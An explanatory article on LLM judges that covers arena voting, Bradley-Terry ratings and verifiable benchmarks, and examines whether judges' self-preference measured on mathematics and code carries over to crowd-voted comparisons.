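# Do LLM judges show the same biases on crowd-voted arenas as on verifiable benchmarks?

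## What are an arena, a verifiable benchmark and an LLM judge?

Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM that picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Developers and researchers often use LLM judges to grade other models' answers because most questions can be answered in many acceptable ways, which makes the answers hard to grade by rule and slow to grade by hand.

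An LLM judge may be biased towards the answer that comes first in its prompt, the longer answer, or the one it wrote itself. Researchers can measure these biases most easily on mathematics and code, where anyone can check which answer is right. But much of the demand for LLM judges is for work such as advice, essays and explanations, where the only available standard is what readers prefer. Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, provides a large public record of such preferences. A bias measured on mathematics may not have the same size, or even the same meaning, when the standard is a crowd's votes.

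### One battle on an arena

An arena is a public platform where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley opened the best-known one in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena, and a company its founders set up in 2025 runs it. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reported 4,700 votes on nine models after the first week. The text leaderboard published on 22 November (Arena, 2026) uses 9,241,799 votes to rank 427 models. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries when it dropped the "LM" from its name.

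In a single comparison, or battle, the user types any prompt. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can keep chatting with both models before voting. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists four voting options: one answer, the other, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Arena, *How It Works*), and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing don't affect the ranking. Answers sometimes include the model's name or its maker's, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out those conversations.

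A crowd vote is one person's choice between two answers to one prompt. The voter gives no reasons and follows no shared marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because a large and varied group of users could hardly apply one marking scale consistently, but each user can say which of two answers they like better.

### From votes to scores

Votes on pairs do not yet make a ranking. Most leaderboards of this kind get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives every competitor a single number for its strength. If model A has strength α and model B has strength β, then

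P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and only the difference between the two numbers matters. To fit the model, a program searches for the set of strengths that would have made the observed votes most probable. (This is ordinary logistic regression.)

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Differences in strength add up, so the odds multiply, and the statistical model predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, a win probability of 69%, even if voters have never compared A with C. A site can therefore rank hundreds of models even when voters have rarely or never compared many of the pairs. This assumes that one number per model is enough. A model that writes superb code and dull poetry still gets a single strength, whose value depends on how many voters asked for code.

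Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which updates scores after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) why it switched away from Elo. Most models stay the same from week to week and the site keeps every vote, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS also decided to count a tie as half a win and half a loss.

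The scores on the leaderboard are Bradley-Terry strengths in different units. The blogger realcwl, in a walk-through of the method, gives the two constants: the formula uses 10 in place of e, and a scale of 400. Arena then adds 1,000 to bring the numbers into the range familiar from chess, a change it describes as purely cosmetic. For displayed scores a and b, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

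On the November 2026 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first at 1,527, and IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B scored 1,305. The 222-point gap gives odds of 10^(222/400), or about 3.59 to 1, so Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Granite about 78% of the time. By the same calculation, it should win 63% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 1,436, and 51% against the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, at 1,520.

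That last figure is close to 50%, so it takes many votes to distinguish it from an even match. With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error on the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the lead. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a model to join the leaderboard and notes that most models collect more. Arena also publishes each model's "rank spread", the best and worst ranks its margin of error allows. LMArena's published ranking code can add further terms to the regression. The site uses this for style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

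### Tasks with an answer key

A verifiable benchmark is a set of tasks whose answers a rule can check. For mathematics, the rule may be that the answer must match a known number. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Well-known examples are GSM-8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

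*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, includes a school-level problem that asks for the total price of five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45. The answer key gives $280. One model answered $115 and another $295, and both are wrong under the rule that an answer must match the key. Applying this rule doesn't depend on taste and gives the same mark every time.

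The rule checks only the final answer, so a correct total at the end of an unreadable explanation passes. Chiang and colleagues add that fixed test sets can leak into the data that developers train models on, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write down a definitive answer. They sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh and whether the measure is a known answer or human preference. GSM-8K is fixed and has known answers, while Arena is fresh and uses human preference. Comparing a judge's behaviour on the two therefore means changing both the questions and the standard.

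### The LLM judge

In the pairwise format, the judge receives the user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the answers influence it. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or tie. They also describe a variant in which the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10, and another in which the prompt includes a reference solution.

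The bookshop problem shows why a reference solution can matter. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the two wrong answers, it declared $295 correct. In its explanation, it calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295. It got $280 when given the problem on its own, so the wrong answers had apparently misled it. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the judging prompt, the count fell to 3 of 20.

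This repair isn't available for open questions, which have no answer key. In another of the study's examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds (the money supply increases), and then asks how this affects daily life. One model answered the follow-up by repeating itself. The other gave three tidy examples, and GPT-4 preferred it, calling the answer "relevant and accurate". But in the first example, interest rates on mortgages and car loans go up, when bond purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4 missed this error, though the answer was still the better of the two and most readers would probably have picked it too.

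To find out how well LLM judges match people, Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. On the first-turn questions, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. On a sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the voters on 87% of the pairs without ties.

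These numbers did a great deal for the reputation of LLM judges, but they exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The numbers therefore leave out the pairs where order alone changed GPT-4's verdict. With ties included, its agreement with humans falls to 66% on MT-Bench and 64% on the Arena sample. Humans agreed with each other 63% of the time on MT-Bench, and random guessing would give 33%.

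Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for close matches to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The models compared in 2023 ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. The top fifteen entries on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard are within 34 points of each other, so even the first should beat the fifteenth only about 55% of the time. Average agreement across the 2023 models is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would agree with voters on models this close.

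The same study gave the first list of biases in LLM judges. A judge shows position bias when its verdict depends on which answer comes first, verbosity bias (later usually called length bias) when it prefers longer answers even if they are no better, and self-enhancement bias (now more often called self-preference) when it chooses its own answer over another model's. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the first two by experiment but could not settle the third. Compared with the human experts, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The data were limited, the differences were small, and a controlled test was hard to design because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

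### Benchmarks that replace the voters

Collecting votes takes time and users, and a developer who wants to test a new version every day may lack both. Such a developer can use an LLM-judged preference benchmark, which has a fixed list of prompts and an LLM judge in place of voters.

In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer the same 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then compares each pair of answers, in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of those probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues present the benchmark as a cheap approximation to Chatbot Arena, which they treat as a "silver standard" rather than a gold one because internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are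 harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

Arena-Hard-Auto works in much the same way but uses harder prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced it together with BenchBuilder, a pipeline that uses language models to pick challenging prompts from large collections of real user requests, including Chatbot Arena's. The benchmark has 500 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* documents a version in which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, on a five-level scale. An evaluation costs about $20, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings.

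The 98.6% figure measures system-level agreement, which is agreement on the order of whole models, while the 85% on MT-Bench measures instance-level agreement, which is agreement on single pairs of answers. A judge can get many pairs wrong and still rank the models correctly if its mistakes cancel out, but biased mistakes are the least likely to do so.

In both designs, the judge and the baseline also come from the same model family. If GPT-4 favours text like its own, every model from another family loses some of its win rate, but the ranking among those models might not change.

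### Three comparisons that look alike

Bias here means a systematic departure from a stated reference that depends on something other than quality. Random errors do not count, however frequent. Applying this definition requires naming the reference, and studies of LLM judges use several. Results from three different comparisons are often presented together as if they measured the same thing.

When researchers compare a judge with an answer key, any disagreement is the judge's error. They can collect the cases where the judge picked a wrong answer over a right one and check whether the wrong answer tended to come first, be longer, or be the judge's own. Any such tendency is a bias against the truth. However, an answer key can only be used to rank a pair in which one answer is right and the other wrong. It can't be used to rank the two bookshop answers, or two correct proofs when one is elegant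 and the other a mess.

Comparing a judge with crowd votes measures whether it shares the voters' preferences, not whether it is correct. If the judge and the voters favour long answers by the same amount, the judge shows no length bias on this measure, even if both are rewarding padding. A judge that ignored length would appear biased towards short answers. The comparison also misses mistakes that the judge and the voters share. If an Arena user had also voted for the $295 answer, GPT-4 would have matched the vote perfectly. A difference between the judge and the votes therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong.

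Comparing crowd votes with an answer key does not involve an LLM judge. Bias here means a fault in the voters, such as a habit of choosing the confident answer over the correct one. Researchers can run this test only on arena prompts that have a checkable answer, and many prompts do not. Crowd votes are not themselves an answer key, since voters can miss mistakes. Chiang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters who overlooked factual errors.

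Knowing two of these comparisons does not give the third. Suppose that, on 100 pairs with a key, the judge picks the right answer in 90 and the voters in 80. The judge and the voters agree on 90 pairs if the judge's 10 errors all fall among the voters' 20, but on only 70 if none of the errors overlap. Accuracy on pairs with a key does not set even these limits on agreement for prompts without one.

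## What do tasks with known answers show about judges that favour their own output?

A judge that often picks its own answers may be writing better answers than its rivals. This is hard to rule out for essays or advice, where a reader could reasonably defend either choice. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used tasks with an answer key to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer and that answer is better according to the key, from harmful self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer although only the other one is right.

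### Eleven judges and seven fixed opponents

The judges were 11 openly available models: four Llama 3 models from Meta, two Gemma 2 models from Google and five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. They have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the internal values a model learns in training. The "72B" in a name such as Qwen2.5-72B means 72 billion parameters.

Each judge first answered questions from MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, from which the researchers drew 1,000) and MBPP+ (short Python programming tasks with unit tests). All 11 judges then compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponent models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. In some earlier studies, a group of models judged one another, so each judge had a different set of opponents, and a high rate of self-preference could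 have come from the judge or from weak opponents.

Every judge saw each pair in both orders, to limit position bias, and replied with a single letter for one answer, the other or a tie, with no room to reason first. The prompts for MATH500 and MMLU asked about "quality", while the MBPP+ prompt asked which function was more accurate. Under the "quality" wording, a judge could arguably prefer a clear explanation with a wrong result to a muddled one with the right result, and the answer key would count that choice as an error.

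### Four measures and a worked example

Chen and colleagues use four measures, all of them percentages and easy to confuse. The self-preference ratio ignores the answer key:

self-preference ratio = (pairs where the judge picks its own answer) / (all pairs)

The other three use only pairs in which exactly one answer is right:

judge accuracy = (pairs where the judge picks the right answer) / (pairs with exactly one right answer)

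legitimate ratio = (pairs where the judge picks its own answer and only that answer is right) / (pairs where the judge picks its own answer and exactly one answer is right)

harmful propensity = (pairs where the judge picks its own answer and only the other is right) / (pairs where only the other answer is right)

Take an invented judge with ten pairs, and assume it gives the same verdict in both orders.

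| Pairs | Judge's own answer | Other answer | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | wrong | own |
| 7 | wrong | right | own |
| 8 | wrong | right | other |
| 9 | right | right | own |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | tie |

The judge picks its own answer in eight of the ten pairs, a self-preference ratio of 80%. Exactly one answer is right in each of pairs 1 to 8, and the judge picks it in seven of them, so its accuracy is 87.5%. It picks its own answer in seven of those eight pairs, and that answer is right in six of the seven, so its legitimate ratio is 86%. Only the other answer is right in pairs 7 and 8. The judge picks its own answer in one of the two, so its harmful propensity is 50%.

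### Mostly right, and usually wrong when it errs

Models that solved more of the problems were also better judges of them. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the task and its accuracy as a judge was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Within the Qwen family, judge accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54% for the 3B model to 92% for the 72B model. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eleven judges. The usual 95% interval for the MMLU correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.92, and it may be too narrow because it treats the judges as independent when they come from only three families.

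Stronger judges also chose their own answers more often. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer in 1.7% of pairs and Qwen2.5-72B in 55%. Most of the larger model's choices of its own answer were deserved, with a legitimate ratio of about 97%. But when only the other model had the right answer, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time (its harmful propensity).

The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when a weaker model is right. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B and a weaker model produce 100 pairs of answers with exactly one right answer in each, and Qwen's answer is right in 96 of them. If Qwen picks its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it makes about 3.4 harmful choices. Its legitimate ratio is then 96 out of 99.4, or 96.5%.

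A judge that always picked itself would have a legitimate ratio of 96% on those same pairs, so a high ratio is weak evidence of good judgment. The ratio mostly reflects how much better the judge is than its opponents, and it falls when the opponents are good. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 87% on MATH500, 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+. The last two figures rest on few cases, since Qwen preferred itself on only 43 of the 1,000 MMLU questions. Still, the finding that strong models prefer themselves "mostly legitimately" comes largely from comparisons with weaker models, and the leading models on an arena are much closer to one another in ability.

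The 86% also needs care, because it is an average of seven rates, one per opponent, rather than a share of all the cases. The rate was 100% against five of the opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak opponents seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% rates are probably based on only a few problems. Against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on 432 of 500 problems, and its legitimate ratio of 99.1% means that at most four of those choices were harmful. Pooling the cases would give the stronger opponents more weight and probably bring the figure well below 86%.

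Chen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models have a higher harmful propensity, meaning that they have more trouble recognising when they are wrong. The smallest and largest judges in each family give partial support:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 30% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 73% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 48% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 47% | 40% |
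| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 74% | 63% |

The rate rises clearly with size in five of the nine comparisons (all three for Qwen, one each for Llama and Gemma) and hardly changes in the other four. It can also differ between models of the same size and family. On MBPP+, Llama-3.1-70B had a harmful propensity of 68%, against 44% for the newer Llama-3.3-70B.

The harmful propensity also seems to count verdicts differently from the self-preference ratio. Against GPT-4o on MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B has a self-preference ratio of 1.2%, or six problems out of 500, and a harmful propensity of 36.3%. Six or fewer harmful choices can't produce that rate, so the propensity must include verdicts that the ratio leaves out, perhaps those that changed with the order of the answers. So the two numbers can't be combined for small judges, which rarely committed to their own answer.

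### Why a judge might pick its own wrong answer

A judge can prefer its own answer without recognising it. To judge a mathematics problem, a model has to work out the answer again, at least roughly. If it made an algebra mistake when it first answered, it may well repeat the mistake when judging, and its own answer will then match the new result. It would favour another model's answer with the same mistake just as readily. For this reason, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) added a control group to these data. With that control, the harmful self-preference almost disappears on MATH500, but much of it remains on MMLU.

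The MMLU results also hint that more than authorship is involved. When only the opponent was right, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer every time against Llama-3.2-1B and 21% of the time against GPT-4o. Most of the other judges show a similar gap. A very small model can guess the right option and explain it badly, and a judge that relies on the explanation will reject it. GPT-4o's correct answers probably came with better explanations.

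A reading comprehension example shows more concretely how an argument can mislead a judge. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025), a set of slides by one of Chen's co-authors, uses a question about how the ship in Alfred Coppel's story "The Starbusters" found its way through an alien cosmos. The choice is between the crew calculating the route and sighting alien stars. One model's response chooses calculation and cites a character's astrogation as evidence. The judge has to decide whether that evidence settles the question, and if it wrote the response, it has presumably already found the evidence convincing. The slides also report that stronger judges lose more accuracy on the questions they themselves get wrong.

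### Reasoning before the verdict

If a judge repeats its mistake because it has to answer at once, letting it work through the problem should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with five of the judges. In one condition the model gave only a letter, as before. In another it wrote out its reasoning first, usually in 100 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). For a third, the researchers switched to five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, built on matching Llama and Qwen models. These wrote roughly 400 to 1,500 tokens before the verdict. The harmful propensity, averaged over the five judges, fell each time:

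| Benchmark | Letter only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The comparison between a letter and short reasoning is cleaner because the model stays the same. The long-reasoning models were trained differently and wrote their own answers to the questions, so both the judge and the set of problems it got wrong changed. The results in the last column may therefore partly reflect different errors rather than better judging of the same ones.

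The gains were smaller on MMLU, where many questions depend on knowing a fact. More thinking can help a judge find a slip in a calculation or a bug in a function, but not recall a fact it never learned. This fits the idea that repeated mistakes cause much of the harmful preference on mathematics and code. It is also hard to predict how reasoning would affect a judge of essays, because essays contain no calculations to redo.

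### Results on newer judges

All 11 judges date from 2024 and are far behind the best current models. Later studies have used newer judges, but none repeats the full design. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) applies essentially the same definition of harm to five judges, including Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, and examines ways to reduce the effect by disguising who wrote an answer.

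*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) covers 20 widely used models and compares answers of equal quality, so a judge that consistently prefers its own answer is biased. Capability was often unrelated to the size of this bias, and sometimes the more capable models were more biased. A more capable judge is therefore not reliably less biased, but the study does not show that self-preference generally rises with capability. It also cannot test the 86% figure, because when the answers are equally good, the judge's own answer is never the worse one.

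*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent* (2026) reports the clearest conflicting result. It tested four models on instruction-following tasks that a rule can check. Each model accepted or rejected a correction to an answer it had written, rather than choosing between two finished answers, and a check had already confirmed that the correction was good. If the models were strongly attached to their own work, they should have rejected good corrections unusually often, but the study found little or no such tendency. When they did reject one, 97% of the reasons they gave concerned supposed flaws in the correction, not a preference for the original.

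The sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 percentage points, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. Revising also differs from judging, since a specific correction directs the model that wrote the answer to its mistake. The result counts against the idea that models keep their own answers whenever they can, but it is weaker evidence of how they choose between two complete solutions.

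### The argument for subjective tasks

Chen and colleagues expect the pattern they found to carry over to subjective tasks, partly because they think self-preference comes from the model rather than the task. A judge may assign higher probability to text in a familiar style, or it may have picked up preferences when it was trained to be a helpful assistant, and either would affect its judgments on any task. They also point out that subjective tasks have checkable parts. For example, judging a persuasive essay involves checking its facts and logic as well as assessing its style. This expectation rests on argument rather than measurement, though the study also includes a separate experiment on LMArena data.

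There is good evidence that some of the causes lie in the model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied summaries, a task without an answer key. They found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and of people with better-than-chance accuracy. They then trained models further to change this ability, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Because this was an intervention and not just a comparison of existing models, it is fairly strong evidence that something in the judge's reaction to its own text drives the preference.

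*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found self-preference outside mathematics and code, on medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Removing the rubric (the marking scheme) did not weaken the effect. The study also cites *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that self-preference persists even when every item in the rubric is objective. The preference apparently does not depend on judges being told which model wrote each answer. Telling them reduced the effect slightly, although the researchers had expected it to grow.

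So self-preference does appear on both kinds of task. That is not enough for Chen and colleagues' argument, because a cause inside the model can have a larger effect on some tasks than on others. In their own results, Llama-3.3-70B had a harmful propensity of 34% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, and a different judge had the highest rate on each of the three benchmarks. If the rate on mathematics does not predict the rate on multiple-choice questions, it is unlikely to predict the rate on love letters or travel plans.

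The mix of causes behind self-preference probably also changes with the task. A judge can prefer a familiar style in an essay as easily as in a proof, but it can repeat a wrong calculation only where there is something to calculate. To the extent that the harmful self-preference on MATH500 comes from repeated errors, it gives little reason to expect the same on a poem.

Many prompts have parts that can be checked, such as the Federal Reserve question from the MT-Bench study, and some arena prompts can be checked almost in full. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* tracks categories that include mathematics and instruction following alongside creative writing. The measured size of each category depends partly on the language model that assigns the labels. For example, the recorded share of instruction-following prompts fell after 17 April 2025 largely because LMArena had replaced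 a Llama 3 model with a stricter classifier, DeepSeek-V3.

But a checkable part of an answer only matters here if it decides which answer should win. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt ask whether pairwise preferences reflect differences in capability or biases such as a taste for length, and argue that pairwise comparisons do reveal which models are more accurate. That is encouraging for ranking models, but it doesn't tell us whether a judge's choice in a single pair is legitimate. Suppose a judge compares its own essay, which has one wrong date and the more persuasive argument, with a rival essay that has no factual errors, and prefers its own. An answer key can show that the date is wrong, but not how much the error should count against the argument, so it can't show whether the judge's choice is legitimate or harmful.

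## Does the same self-preference appear when crowd votes are the reference?

Crowd voters judge whole answers, so their votes provide a reference for an essay with one wrong date as well as for an arithmetic problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) compared eight LLM judges with votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 nearly always agreed with voters who had picked its answer, but it disagreed more than half the time with voters who had picked the other one. These results are consistent with strong self-preference, but an unbiased judge could also produce them.

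### How GPT-4 scored 0.52

The votes come from 33,000 conversations that Zheng and colleagues released. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six small open models, including Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. All eight had also answered prompts on the site, so each could compare its own answers with other models'. The judging prompt did not identify which answer was the judge's own. Wataoka and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders, took the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its verdict, and averaged the results across the two orders.

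Their measure comes from research on fairness in automated decisions, where it is called equal opportunity. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if, among the people who would repay a loan, it approves the same share from every group. For a judge, the two groups are its own answers and everyone else's, and the voter decides which answer deserved to win:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voter picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voter picked that one)

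Each term is a recall, the share of votes for or against the judge's own answer that the judge matches. A judge that always picked its own answer would score 1 − 0 = 1, and one that flipped a coin would score 0. A negative score means the judge matches a larger share of the votes against its own answer than of the votes for it.

The counts for GPT-4 cover the pairs that include one of its answers and have a clear winner:

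| | GPT-4 picks its own answer | GPT-4 picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter picked GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| Voter picked the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |

The recalls are 1,852/1,960 = 0.9449 and 118/278 = 0.4245, a difference of 0.520. The second recall is computed from only 278 pairs, but the usual 95% interval for the difference is about 0.46 to 0.58, so sampling error can't explain it.

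GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also scored clearly above zero. The other five scored close to zero, and three of them (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) were slightly negative. So even by its own measure, the study did not find that judges in general favour themselves on arena prompts.

The second row of the table shows that GPT-4 picked its own answer in 160 of the 278 pairs (58%) where the voter preferred the other one. This rate corresponds to the harmful propensity measured on verifiable tasks, with a vote in place of the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B's harmful propensity on MATH500 was 86%, but in those cases the judge was wrong according to the answer key, whereas GPT-4 only disagreed with one anonymous user in each pair.

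The paper's example of self-preference shows how small the difference between two answers may be. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see the user's surroundings, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to listing items such as blue jeans and blueberries. The voter preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer. When the two models acted as judges, each preferred its own answer, but only GPT-4's choice counts against it because it disagreed with the voter.

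The self-preference can look much smaller when the same counts are compared as win rates. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and voters picked GPT-4's answer in 1,960 (87.6%). Replacing the votes with GPT-4's verdicts would have raised its win rate on these pairs by only 2.3 percentage points.

### An unbiased judge with the same score

Suppose that GPT-4's answer really is the better one in 94.4% of pairs. "Better" can simply mean the answer that most users would choose. Suppose also that any single vote is right 92.3% of the time, that the judge is right 95% of the time no matter who wrote the answer, and that the voter's errors and the judge's errors are independent. This judge has no self-preference. In 10,000 pairs, the expected counts are:

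| | Voter picks GPT-4's answer | Voter picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer is better (9,440 pairs) | 8,713 | 727 |
| The other answer is better (560 pairs) | 43 | 517 |
| All pairs | 8,756 | 1,244 |
| Judge agrees with the voter | 8,280 | 527 |

The recalls are 8,280/8,756 = 0.946 and 527/1,244 = 0.424. Their difference is 0.522, almost exactly GPT-4's score.

The gap arises because 727 of the 1,244 votes against GPT-4 are mistakes. Voters err in fewer than 8% of pairs, but GPT-4's answer is better so often that they have far more chances to err against it than in its favour. A good judge picks GPT-4's answer in nearly all of those 727 cases, and the measure counts each of these correct choices as self-preference.

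So the equal-opportunity score can't distinguish a biased judge from the combined effect of noisy votes and unequal models. Wataoka and colleagues note that the measure is not ideal if the reference is itself biased, but in this example random voting errors are enough to cause the problem even though the voters are unbiased.

The example doesn't show that GPT-4 was unbiased. It has three adjustable numbers, and GPT-4's table has only three free proportions, so a close match was always likely. Other assumptions fit the same counts equally well. If votes are right 97% of the time and GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, GPT-4 must be picking its own answer in 47% of the pairs where the other is better, but rejecting it in only 5% of the pairs where it is better. That would be a large bias. Which reading is right depends on a difference of less than five points in the accuracy of the votes,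 and that accuracy can't be estimated from these counts.

Assuming independent errors also makes the judge look less biased. Voters and judges probably find the same pairs difficult, and they may share some preferences, such as for longer answers. Shared errors would make the judge agree with mistaken votes more often, which would shrink the artificial gap. The 0.52 figure probably overstates GPT-4's self-preference, but by an unknown amount.

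Noise in the votes also affects the comparison between judges. It raises the score of a model that wins most of its battles, lowers the score of one that loses most of them, and has no average effect on one that wins half. The effect is smaller for a poor judge, which is less reliable at overruling mistaken votes. GPT-4 was the strongest of the eight models both as a writer and as a judge, so noise would raise its score the most. The slightly negative scores of the three weak models are also consistent with noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo is harder to explain this way because it was strong by the standards of that dataset yet scored close to zero, though it may have been too poor a judge for the effect to show.

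In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a related problem without using crowd votes. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers and first measured family preference by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The resulting scores had a 0.95 correlation with the strength of the families. Qwen, the strongest family, looked heavily biased, and Yi, the weakest, looked neutral. Separating family preference from model strength requires information beyond a judge's verdicts and one vote per pair.

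### Predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues also offer an explanation for self-preference, which is that judges favour text they find predictable and their own text happens to be predictable to them. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

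Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. Lower values mean the text is closer to what the model would have written itself.

The researchers computed the perplexity of both answers in each pair, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer in each group. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b all favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than the voters did. These small models are unlikely to have just been better than people at spotting quality, so noise in the votes is a less plausible explanation here than for GPT-4's score.

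They then split the pairs into those with and without the judge's own answer. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose the lower-perplexity answer about equally often in both sets. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. If perplexity explains the preference, authorship matters only because a judge's own answers have lower perplexity for it, as they did on average for every judge tested.

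Wataoka and colleagues could not test the perplexity explanation on GPT-4, the judge with by far the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI's models did not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also reacted to perplexity more than voters did, but the dataset has no votes on those models' own answers, so it could not show whether they favoured themselves. For GPT-4, the paper suggests a slightly different explanation, that a model that closely follows its maker's policies, such as stating its limits before answering, may reward other text that follows them too.

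Later studies support a weaker version of the perplexity account. Awuni and colleagues showed judges answers from another model in their family and from other families, but never their own. Judges typically gave tokens in the same-family answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for tokens in answers from other families. Controlling for this difference in a statistical model of the verdicts reduced the same-family effect by 61%. The researchers describe this reduction as an association, since predictability and family are correlated for many reasons.

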